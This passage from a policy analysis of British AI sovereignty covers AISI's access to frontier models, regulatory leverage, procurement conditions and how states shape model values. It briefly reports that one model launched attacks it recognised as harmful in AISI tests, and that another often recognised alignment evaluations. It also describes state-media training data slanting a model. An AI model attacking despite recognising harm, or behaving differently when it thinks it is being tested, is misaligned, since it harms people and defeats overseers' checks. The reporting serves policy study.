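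The request had no evident legal force, unlike the export order of June. But the company had lost its newest products for eighteen days that summer, so it had good reason to treat a request from the same government as more than a suggestion. AISI could presumably buy access to Opus 5.5 once it was on sale, like any customer, but that would not have given it a helpful-only version or the chance to report a fault before the launch. AISI did not have even ordinary access to Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged.

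The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Neither the White House nor the companies confirmed this at the time, but AISI's later work suggests that the report was correct. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published in December, describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which in 96 per cent of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The same month, AISI published hacking tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which would have been hard to arrange without OpenAI's help.

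AISI therefore needs consent from both the developer and the US government, and in September it lost both at once. It regained them in about a month, which is quick for a dispute between governments, but Anthropic released at least two models in that time.

### Why the White House changed its mind

The Telegraph credited AISI's access to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. Both Butcher and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) repeat this, but they rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as one source. The explanation is plausible, because AISI matters to Burnham's plans for AI regulation and ministers had good reason to press for its access. But they also had reason to take the credit afterwards, and neither account mentions anything Narayan offered in return.

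Another possibility is that the Trump administration was becoming more sympathetic to safety work in general. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls the reversal a sign of a softer stance. Its best evidence is that on 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. But a government can tighten its rules at home without letting foreigners test its companies' products. According to Kommersant, Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models, and Butcher found the two governments still divided over regulation.

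There may also have been less to reverse than the headlines suggested. The White House had asked the companies to hold models back until American agencies had tested them, so the restriction on any one model would have ended once that testing was done. By October the agencies may have finished testing the September models, or become confident that they could always go first. This would explain why the dispute ended so quickly and why Anthropic expected from the start to widen access. It fits less well with the Telegraph's report that AISI had regained access to models before release, which sounds like a change of policy for future models too. Both could be true if American agencies still test first and AISI tests after them but before launch.

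These explanations are compatible. Only the lobbying has been reported as a cause, and it probably succeeded more easily because Washington had already shown that it could decide who tests first, and because it had little to lose by letting AISI back in. If so, Britain's access is secure only while the US still has little to lose by allowing it.

### Testing compared with buying shares

AISI has seen an unreleased Anthropic model and got the company to redesign its safeguards. Its annual budget of £66 million would buy about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic at the $445 billion valuation used earlier, and a shareholder that small could not expect such access or influence. AISI's staff can also use what they learn from one developer when they test the next, while a share gives its owner a vote in only one company.

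The costs of testing and ownership are hard to compare because AISI spends its money, whereas the fund may get its money back. If the government borrows at 4.5 per cent, holding £500 million of shares costs £22.5 million a year in interest, about a third of AISI's budget, and good investments could earn more than that interest. AISI also uses public supercomputers and the knowledge of the intelligence agencies, and its budget may not include the full cost of these.

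The main argument for testing is that it has produced results, since developers have described specific changes that resulted from AISI's work. There is no comparable public account of a company changing a model because the fund held its shares. The fund is young, so this could change, though probably not at OpenAI or Anthropic, where it could not afford a meaningful stake.

Ownership has an advantage over testing when the state and the company want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably wanted to know about the jailbreaks that AISI found, because a biological attack planned with their products would be a disaster for them as well. A test report has much less influence if the remedy is to cancel a profitable launch, whereas a shareholder with a contractual veto could insist on it. A foreign government also can't normally cancel a shareholding by making a request, as the White House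 did with AISI's access. But Britain can't buy a veto over the frontier developers at any price it could afford, so testing gives it more influence per pound.

### Whether AISI can afford to give offence

A tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. AISI might publish a bad result late, describe it vaguely or avoid a subject without being told to. Its change of name in February 2025 gives this worry some support, because it stopped emphasising bias shortly after a US administration hostile to such work took office. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that security had been its focus from the start, but AISI had earlier invited grant applications on AI's social effects.

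But AISI's statements since October 2026 have probably been blunter than they would be if its main aim were to please developers. On 23 October, twelve days after its access was reportedly restored, it published the finding that Mythos 5 had attacked in situations where the model recognised that real people would be harmed. A month later its directors wrote to the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

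Neither publication is a severe test, however. The July incident was already public, and Anthropic had published its own analysis. The letter criticised the whole field rather than one company's product. A harder test would be a serious fault in an unreleased model that its developer wanted to launch the following week. Outsiders would not know if AISI had kept quiet about such a fault.

Being gentle with Anthropic would not have helped AISI in September, because it was the White House that asked for AISI to be kept out. AISI may therefore have more reason to worry about offending American officials than about offending developers. That could affect which subjects it studies, or how it describes a model that US agencies have already reported on.

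A legal right to test, discussed in the next section, would remove the developer's power to refuse. Without waiting for Parliament, AISI could also agree with each developer, before testing begins, that it will publish a summary by a fixed date whatever the result, leaving out only dangerous details. A developer could still refuse these terms, but it would have to do so before it knew what the testers would find. Outsiders would also notice if a summary did not appear on time.

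## National law and government purchasing

A government can set rules for any AI company that sells to people in its territory, wherever the company is based. Britain has no such law for frontier models. If it passed one, its market would probably be large enough to make American developers accept testing and reporting, but not redesign their products for everyone. The European Union has such a law and a much larger market, but so far the law has mostly changed developers' procedures and paperwork.

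### When a company complies

A company complies with a rule when the profit it would lose by leaving the market exceeds the cost of complying. In symbols, it complies if R × s × m > C, where

- R is its worldwide revenue in a year
- s is the share of that revenue that comes from the market
- m is the profit margin on those sales
- C is the yearly cost of complying.

Suppose a developer earns £40 billion a year and keeps 40 per cent of each sale after paying for the computing behind it. Britain provides 3 per cent of its revenue, the same as Britain's share of global cloud demand, and the EU provides 15 per cent.

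Britain: £40 billion × 0.03 × 0.4 = £480 million a year

EU: £40 billion × 0.15 × 0.4 = £2.4 billion a year

These amounts are the most that Britain and the EU could each make the developer spend. If testing and reporting cost £50 million a year, the developer accepts them in both markets. If a rule forces it to drop a feature worldwide, at a cost of £1 billion a year, it complies if the EU imposes the rule but leaves the market if Britain does. The revenue and margin are invented, but the EU's advantage over Britain depends only on the relative size of the two markets.

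The developer may also be able to make a separate version for Britain. If that version cost £100 million a year, the developer would build it and change nothing for other customers. A rule spreads abroad when one version is cheaper than two, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Training a second frontier model costs much more than switching off a feature for one country, so rules about how developers train and test the underlying model are the most likely to spread.

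Some companies will stay and break the rule. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or £1.2 billion in this example. A developer facing £1 billion a year in compliance costs would expect to save money by breaking the rule, unless it thought the yearly chance of the maximum fine was above 83 per cent. A power to take the model off the market is a stronger threat, because it puts the whole £2.4 billion at risk. Britain could set higher fines, but a developer that expected to lose more than £480 million a year by staying would do better to leave.

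The calculation leaves out the harm to Britain if the developer left. If the model saves British businesses £3 billion a year, Britain would lose far more than the developer would, and the developer knows this. But the developer would lose its British customers to a rival, and the largest developers also have staff and offices in London.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, about half the number estimated for GPT-4. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European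 Commission.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. It remained bound by the Act and did not leave the European market. The big Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

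Companies that signed the safety chapter promised to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each covered model and, in most cases, let independent evaluators examine the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks, so for them the code mainly turned existing practice into a commitment to a regulator. The code may have changed more at xAI, which published a finished framework three weeks after signing, although it had promised one at a summit in Seoul the year before and was already late. California passed a law requiring similar documents that September, which makes the EU's effect even harder to isolate.

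A safety framework usually covers a model wherever people use it, so users outside the EU share any benefit. The code does less about values. It requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft also required them to assess large-scale discrimination, but the drafters made this optional.

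The EU has also given companies until August 2027 to bring models already on sale in August 2025 into line with the Act. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and the US government, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, by up to sixteen months. It did not propose changing the timetable for general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act's incident reporting duty may be weaker than it sounds. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty depends on a single definition. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so an episode like Mythos 5's in AISI's July test, which did no harm, might not count.

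Only four months ago, in August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to a model, test it, order its developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn. Most leading developers accepted the EU's rules in the first year, when nobody could fine them, but it is much less certain that they would obey an order that stopped a launch.

A case from Italy is better evidence that one country can change a product. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Three days before its return, OpenAI also gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that the order contributed,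 though other European regulators were asking questions too. Italy's economy is smaller than Britain's, but this was a cheap change to a product's settings, and by the calculation a market of Italy's size could easily obtain it.

### What Britain cannot do

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents or get a developer to act when the two disagree about safety. The committee had opened its inquiry on 13 October with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and it agreed the report four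 weeks later.

The table lists the ten gaps the committee found, with an assessment of what a British law could do about each one when the developer is abroad.

| Gap | Reach over a foreign developer |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | None directly, but the other rules need one |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Good for models on sale in Britain |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Good for models on sale in Britain |
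| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Poor, except at British sites |
| No safety evidence required before release | Good for models on sale in Britain |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Moderate, since incidents abroad are easy to hide |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Good within Britain, none elsewhere |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Poor once anyone can download the model |
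| Inadequate liability and redress | Moderate, if the company has British assets |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Mostly limited to staff in Britain |

The remedies that could reach developers effectively would set conditions on sales in Britain. Parliament could, for example, forbid developers from offering a frontier model to British customers until AISI had examined it for thirty days. A regulator could enforce this by fining the company's British subsidiary, or by asking a court to order cloud companies and app stores to stop supplying the model.

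Ofcom, the communications regulator, already has similar powers over websites under the Online Safety Act 2023. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000. 4chan, which had little to lose in Britain, refused to pay. It and another site had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and paying customers in Britain, so a fine would be much harder for them to ignore.

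A law that made testing a condition of sale would not apply to a model that its developer doesn't sell in Britain. Anthropic withheld two models from AISI in September. Such a law could have covered Opus 5.5, which went on general sale. But Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so Anthropic would have lost no British revenue by continuing to withhold it. Similarly, a power to halt deployment would protect British users from a faulty model, but an attacker in another country could still use that model against a British hospital.

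Britain would find it hardest to regulate what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released. It could require evidence about containment as a condition of sale, but its inspectors would have no power to enter an office in San Francisco. They could inspect Google DeepMind in London, so a law on training would fall most heavily on the frontier developer that had kept its research in Britain.

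The MPs called for targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, new criminal offences for misuse, and an international convention. Of these, the duty to prevent harm would shift the most responsibility to the companies that build models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found in September that developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital that buys a model, for example, would usually struggle to find a fault in it.

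### The government's reply

Ministers have promised an AI law before. Peter Kyle, technology secretary from 2024 to 2025, said Labour would put the voluntary codes on a statutory footing and make frontier labs release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. The government had not done so by July 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer complained that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

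The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so this answer is due by January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned him. According to the transcript in Byrne's (2026) *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. Transparency would include rapid reporting of incidents, and verification might involve independent experts working inside the labs. Burnham offered these principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill.

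A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that such a law would make Britain lose access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Byrne thought that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

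Reynolds spoke a day after the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government says it wants international agreement first but may introduce protections sooner.

The UK government may already be taking some of the powers that Reynolds argued against. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with essential services and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent similar ones. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

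In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. She thinks ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order them to test their models and penalise them if they refuse. The law might apply to a developer because an energy company used its model. Reynolds could reply that a power over particular suppliers is different from a duty to test every release. But if Smith is right, the government has already accepted that Britain can regulate a foreign developer unilaterally. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that some peers want to go further and give ministers emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

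### Lost products and American pressure

Companies do sometimes withhold products because of regulation. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain and the US in March 2023 but delayed its EU launch until July after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new Llama models that could interpret images to companies based in the EU. The British case closest to what Reynolds fears came in early 2025, when the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption option from British users. Removing one feature from one country did Apple little harm, whereas weakening the product for everyone would have damaged its reputation worldwide.

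Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. She attributes the delays to regulatory friction. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent must have other causes, such as privacy law or the companies' own plans. The difference of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better rough guide to what stricter European rules add, and some of that probably comes from EU privacy and competition law. The figures also count short delays and permanent refusals together.

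OpenAI returned to Italy within a month, and the leading American developers kept selling in the EU after the AI Act's duties began. Fear of losing products is still a good reason to avoid expensive or vague rules, but it is a weaker objection to requiring developers to hand over models for testing, since the same developers did this voluntarily for years.

American retaliation is harder to dismiss, because it can harm a country far more than one company's departure can. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. American officials also objected to Britain's order to Apple, and in August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to withdraw it. The Financial Times later reported a new order limited to British users. In December the US paused a technology agreement with Britain,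 reportedly over wider trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax.

Other governments have resisted American pressure. Britain kept that tax when it made a trade deal with the US in May 2025. The EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million in December 2025 despite American threats. The US then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, from entering the country, but the EU kept the law. The EU has a larger market than Canada or Britain, and more ways to retaliate. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman say that Britain lacks the EU's "market-shaping power".

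Britain kept its rules voluntary, but the White House still asked companies in September to withhold models from AISI. A statutory duty to share them could have given the companies a reason to refuse. But if Washington had then ordered them to withhold the models, they would have had to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain.

Britain could reduce both risks by requiring little beyond what the EU already requires. If developers had to send a British regulator the same reports they send the EU's AI Office, they would face almost no extra cost, and Washington would have less reason to single Britain out. Ministers could then save their bargaining power for early access to the most dangerous models. AISI would still be unable to make developers act on its findings. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants regulation to fill that gap.

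### Buying AI on conditions

Public bodies can set conditions through their contracts without waiting for an AI bill. A foreign developer that signs a contract under English law is bound by it, and the buyer can withhold payment or terminate if the developer breaks it. A hospital or ministry could ask for:

- an independent evaluation of the system on the task it will perform
- access to records, so that auditors can investigate mistakes
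- notice before the developer changes or retires the model
- prompt reports of security incidents
- liability for faults that only the developer could have prevented
- data in a form that another supplier can use.

In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, 2025), Turobov explains that audits matter because AISI studies frontier models, while NHS trusts, welfare offices and councils use hundreds of other systems that outsiders can examine only if the vendor agrees. Turobov says auditors need model weights, training data and decision logic. A frontier developer would be very unlikely to give its weights to a council, but it might let auditors run thousands of test cases through the system the council uses.

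How much a buyer can demand depends on how much it spends. Suppose British public bodies provide £200 million of the developer's £1.2 billion in British revenue. At a margin of 40 per cent, those sales earn £80 million a year in profit, enough to pay for evaluations and audits but not for a redesigned model. If many buyers used the same terms, they would have more influence than if each trust negotiated alone.

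Even a very powerful government buyer may find it easier to switch suppliers than to change a supplier's policy. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded that the company allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

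Many British public bodies would find it difficult to change supplier. As part of the June call to end lock-in, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects health data from different organisations, and to build a replacement or find a British one (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The MPs argued that other companies could supply similar software. The break clause gives the NHS bargaining power only if Palantir also believes it could be replaced, so the NHS would need to test an alternative well before the deadline.

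Ministers may extend purchasing conditions beyond the public sector. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, reported in August that they were considering a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. This would put more of a foreign company's British revenue at stake, but banning a major American supplier would risk retaliation.

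Turobov also wants Parliament to reserve a growing share of non-defence public AI contracts for companies that are both British-owned and based in Britain. This is a stricter test than the Sovereign AI fund uses. He expects a predictable market to attract investment, keep talent in the country and help British firms build public services around British values. A large contract could do more for a young company than a £10 million investment, because it brings revenue every year and a customer the company can point to when selling to others.

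The reserved share would have to fit Britain's trade commitments. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, Britain has promised to treat suppliers from the US and other members equally in many larger contracts. It can make exceptions for national security and for small contracts, but a broad quota might require renegotiating those commitments. The quota would also need a rule about the model underlying each product. Without one, a British-owned company could win a reserved contract with a service that runs on Claude or ChatGPT, and the ministry would still depend on an American model.

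## Whose values a model reflects and how a state can change them

Clifford assumed that whoever builds AI decides what values it has, and Turobov hopes British firms will build public services around British values. A firm that builds a service on Claude or ChatGPT has relatively little say over the model's values, because most of them are already trained in. The developer shapes them at several stages, and a foreign government can influence some of these stages much more easily than others.

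### Where a model's values come from

A developer first collects trillions of words of text, mostly from the web, and trains a model to predict what comes next. The model picks up common opinions and assumptions along with grammar and facts. A foreign government can change what is on the web, though it can't choose which text the developer keeps.

Some governments have already influenced the values that models reflect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on additional scripted articles. After only 6,400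 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers.

Llama 2 was small and was trained on little Chinese text, so the effect on a frontier model could be much weaker. The evidence on commercial models is a correlation across 37 countries, in which the models wrote more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional. One of them, Solomon Messing, later found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often than the models in the original study.

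After this first training, people or other AI models compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely. A government could offer a developer thousands of answers rated by its own citizens, but the developer would have to accept them, and they might teach the model little about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations about values and controversial subjects in which users had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with an answer's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness.

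Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In one common method, an AI model scores answers against the written principles, and training favours the highest-scoring answers. Changing a few sentences in such a document could affect every user, so this is probably the stage a government would most like to influence. It can lobby for a new clause or try to require one by law, but the developer writes the text and decides how to apply it.

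The last stage comes when somebody uses the model. A ministry that builds a service with the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each user's question. The ministry could, for example, tell the model to follow English law and stay neutral on assisted dying. The ministry controls the prompt completely, but it affects only that service and can't override the developer's firmest rules.

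Many AI systems search the web before they answer, which gives governments another way to influence the answers. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined AI systems' citations of national news outlets in 16 countries. State-controlled media received 16.7 per cent of the citations when users asked in the country's own language, and 6.0 per cent when they asked in English.

### Measuring national values

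Researchers usually start with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust. They put the questions to a model and compare its answers with each population's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an influential earlier study in which five GPT models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, so Britain has less to correct in such models than Egypt or Japan does.

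*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 of these questions to four models, covering 13 combinations of language and country. It measured the distance between a model's answer and the population's from 0 (identical) to 1. These are the averages for GPT-5.4.

| Prompt | Distance from the country's answers |
|---|---|
| The question in English, with no country named | 0.343 |
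| The user comes from this country | 0.336 |
| Answer as a person from this country | 0.313 |
| Predict how a person from this country would answer | 0.270 |

Asking in the local language without naming a country made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 could therefore predict national opinion better than its ordinary answers suggest. OpenAI could presumably train it to use that knowledge more often, but whether it should is a harder question, because a user in Jordan may not want the answer that most Jordanians would give. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result changed much less, from 0.312 to 0.293 with the prediction prompt. The models still had difficulty with questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which a government might care about more than most.

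The evidence on whether a developer's nationality matters is mixed. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of the country that built it, which supports Clifford's assumption. But Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models, including four Chinese ones, on ten survey questions. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on a standard map of world cultures, including the Chinese models, all landed in the half that puts self-expression above economic and physical security. A developer's country probably does affect a model's values, but most models also seem to share a lean towards self-expression.

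Nguyen and Ahmad were mainly worried about the measurements themselves. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), meaning that the noise was larger than the differences a researcher is looking for. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. When the ratio is high, researchers can't reliably use a question to tell models apart, but this gives much less reason to doubt the lean the models share.

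Survey answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour, even in people. Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their values in questionnaires, then asked what mattered most to them in concrete situations. The questionnaires correctly predicted which of two values a person would put first about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly distinguishes between the principles a model states and the choices it makes in a detailed scenario. An alarming example is Mythos 5, which in AISI's tests launched attacks that it recognised as harmful.

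Suppose British officials persuaded a developer to change how its model discusses assisted dying. Comparing the model's answers to the same few questions before and after would give only weak evidence that anything had changed. The officials would need to word the questions in many ways, ask each one repeatedly and include realistic cases, such as a patient who wants help writing to a doctor.

### Training a national model

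Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages, and published the models, the code and the means to rebuild the training data.

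A standard rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the parameters times the tokens. For the larger Apertus, that is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 1.3 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4, and below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and partner in the project, put the computing time at over 10 million GPU hours, including research on other models. Isambard-AI could supply that in about two and a half months, so Britain already has the hardware to train a model like Apertus. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity, a magazine for Swiss people abroad, put the cost at ten million Swiss francs and called the result "a modern art performance".

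The Swiss team controlled every stage of training, which no foreign government can do with ChatGPT. It filtered toxic text and personal information out of the training data. It also wrote the Swiss AI Charter to cover moral and political subjects, and put a summary in the recommended system prompt. The charter's eleven articles are informed by Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus.

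Even so, Apertus's training relied partly on foreign models. To train it to follow the charter, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score from 1 to 9 how well its answers fitted the charter's Swiss principles. For uncontroversial subjects, the team used an existing reward model, an AI system that scores answers, built on Meta's Llama. There is no particular reason to think that either model distorted the result, but the team found it practical to use Qwen for this even though it had one of Europe's largest supercomputers.

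On general language tests, the larger Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent, about the same as a Llama model of its size. It did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 65.2 per cent against 71.9 for OLMo 2, an American open model with fewer than half as many parameters. None of these was a frontier model. Within weeks of the launch, some users were calling Apertus "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

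Apertus has found users since then. Swissinfo reports four million downloads in the first year and says the current version is catching up with its rivals but still has weaknesses on key tasks. CSCS (2026) announced that version, Apertus 1.5, in July. It can handle images and sound. The Canton of Ticino already uses the first release. One of the project's leaders, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. One download can serve thousands of people or nobody, but Apertus clearly has only a small fraction as many users as ChatGPT.

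### Adapting a foreign model

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, adapts other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes its September release, which is built on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 models and has versions with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. AI Singapore first trained the models on more text, much of it in regional languages. It then had them answer questions and trained them, token by token, towards what a stronger "teacher" model would have written.

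The first step used 32 chips for 114 hours on the smaller model and 187 hours on the larger. Including the second step, the two models took roughly 13,000 GPU hours in total. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $40,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. The Sovereign AI fund's largest award of computing time would cover this about 75 times over.

For that money, the larger model's score on a benchmark of seven Southeast Asian languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Its Tamil score rose from 21.8 to 56.4 and its Burmese score from 5.0 to 31.4. The larger model also improved on tests of local culture in all seven languages, while the smaller model's results were mixed. AI Singapore runs the benchmark itself, but developed the tests with native speakers.

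The cultural tests mostly cover whether a model understands local culture. A model can pass them and still have American values, and this may well be true of SEA-LION. The teacher was also an Nvidia model, so the training rewarded SEA-LION for choosing what that model would have chosen. AI Singapore then merged the results with models that Nvidia had already released. It also kept Nvidia's way of dividing text into tokens, which uses about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer and Lao as an earlier SEA-LION did. AI Singapore thinks this limits how much the models can learn in such languages.

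Adaptation makes it easy to change supplier. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), AI Singapore has built earlier versions on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This helps protect Singapore if one supplier cuts off access, but it has given the country no obvious say in how any of those companies trains its next model.

Other countries have had less success. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in six languages with questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 72.7 per cent and Typhoon, a Thai adaptation of Llama 3, scored 45.8 per cent. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 87.6 per cent and the Korean model HyperClovaX scored 71.7 per cent. All these models are now old, and GPT-4o was presumably far larger than Typhoon. But Typhoon did slightly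 worse in Thai than even the Llama model it was adapted from, which was the same size.

### Helping a leading developer

A government can instead help a leading company improve a model people already use. In 2023 OpenAI worked with the Icelandic government and Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. About forty volunteers wrote and judged answers. This cost Iceland very little, and any improvement could reach everyone who used ChatGPT in Icelandic.

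| | Apertus | SEA-LION v4.8 | Iceland and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Over 10 million GPU hours, shared with other research | About 13,000 GPU hours, plus staff and data | Volunteers' and officials' time |
| Largest model | 70 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters | GPT-4, size undisclosed |
| What the country controls | Every stage of training | Only the later stages | What it offers the developer |
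| Who gets the result | People who choose Apertus | People who choose SEA-LION | ChatGPT's Icelandic-speaking users |

Iceland's project got OpenAI's attention because the company also wanted its model to write good Icelandic. AISI's safety tests have worked for a similar reason. A request to change a model's position on a moral question would not have the benefit of a shared interest, and the reference to "democratic values" in Britain's memorandum with OpenAI would be little help because the term is undefined.

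A government can also help without any agreement, by publishing material that developers want. Waight and colleagues point out that state media is plentiful in training data partly because it is free, while many publishers of good journalism are making their work harder to collect. A democratic government could publish its laws, court judgments, health advice and archives in a form developers can easily use. This would help models get British law and history right. Flooding the web with articles praising its own policies would be a deliberate attempt to slant models in its favour, which other states seem to have done by accident.

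### Cultural values and shared safety properties

Ditchley's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI*, the outline for a March 2026 conference, counts the alignment of AI systems with "domestic laws and norms" as part of sovereignty. Countries differ in their languages, histories, laws and manners. A tenant in Leeds needs advice based on English law, and a Korean user may expect more deference to an elderly relative than a British one would. But nearly every country would want a model to be honest with its users, refuse to help make a nerve agent and accept correction from the people responsible for it.

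The boundary is unclear in places. People who agree that a model should be honest may disagree about how bluntly it should tell a patient that he is dying. Governments that would all forbid a model from helping to make a nerve agent disagree about which political movements are extremist.

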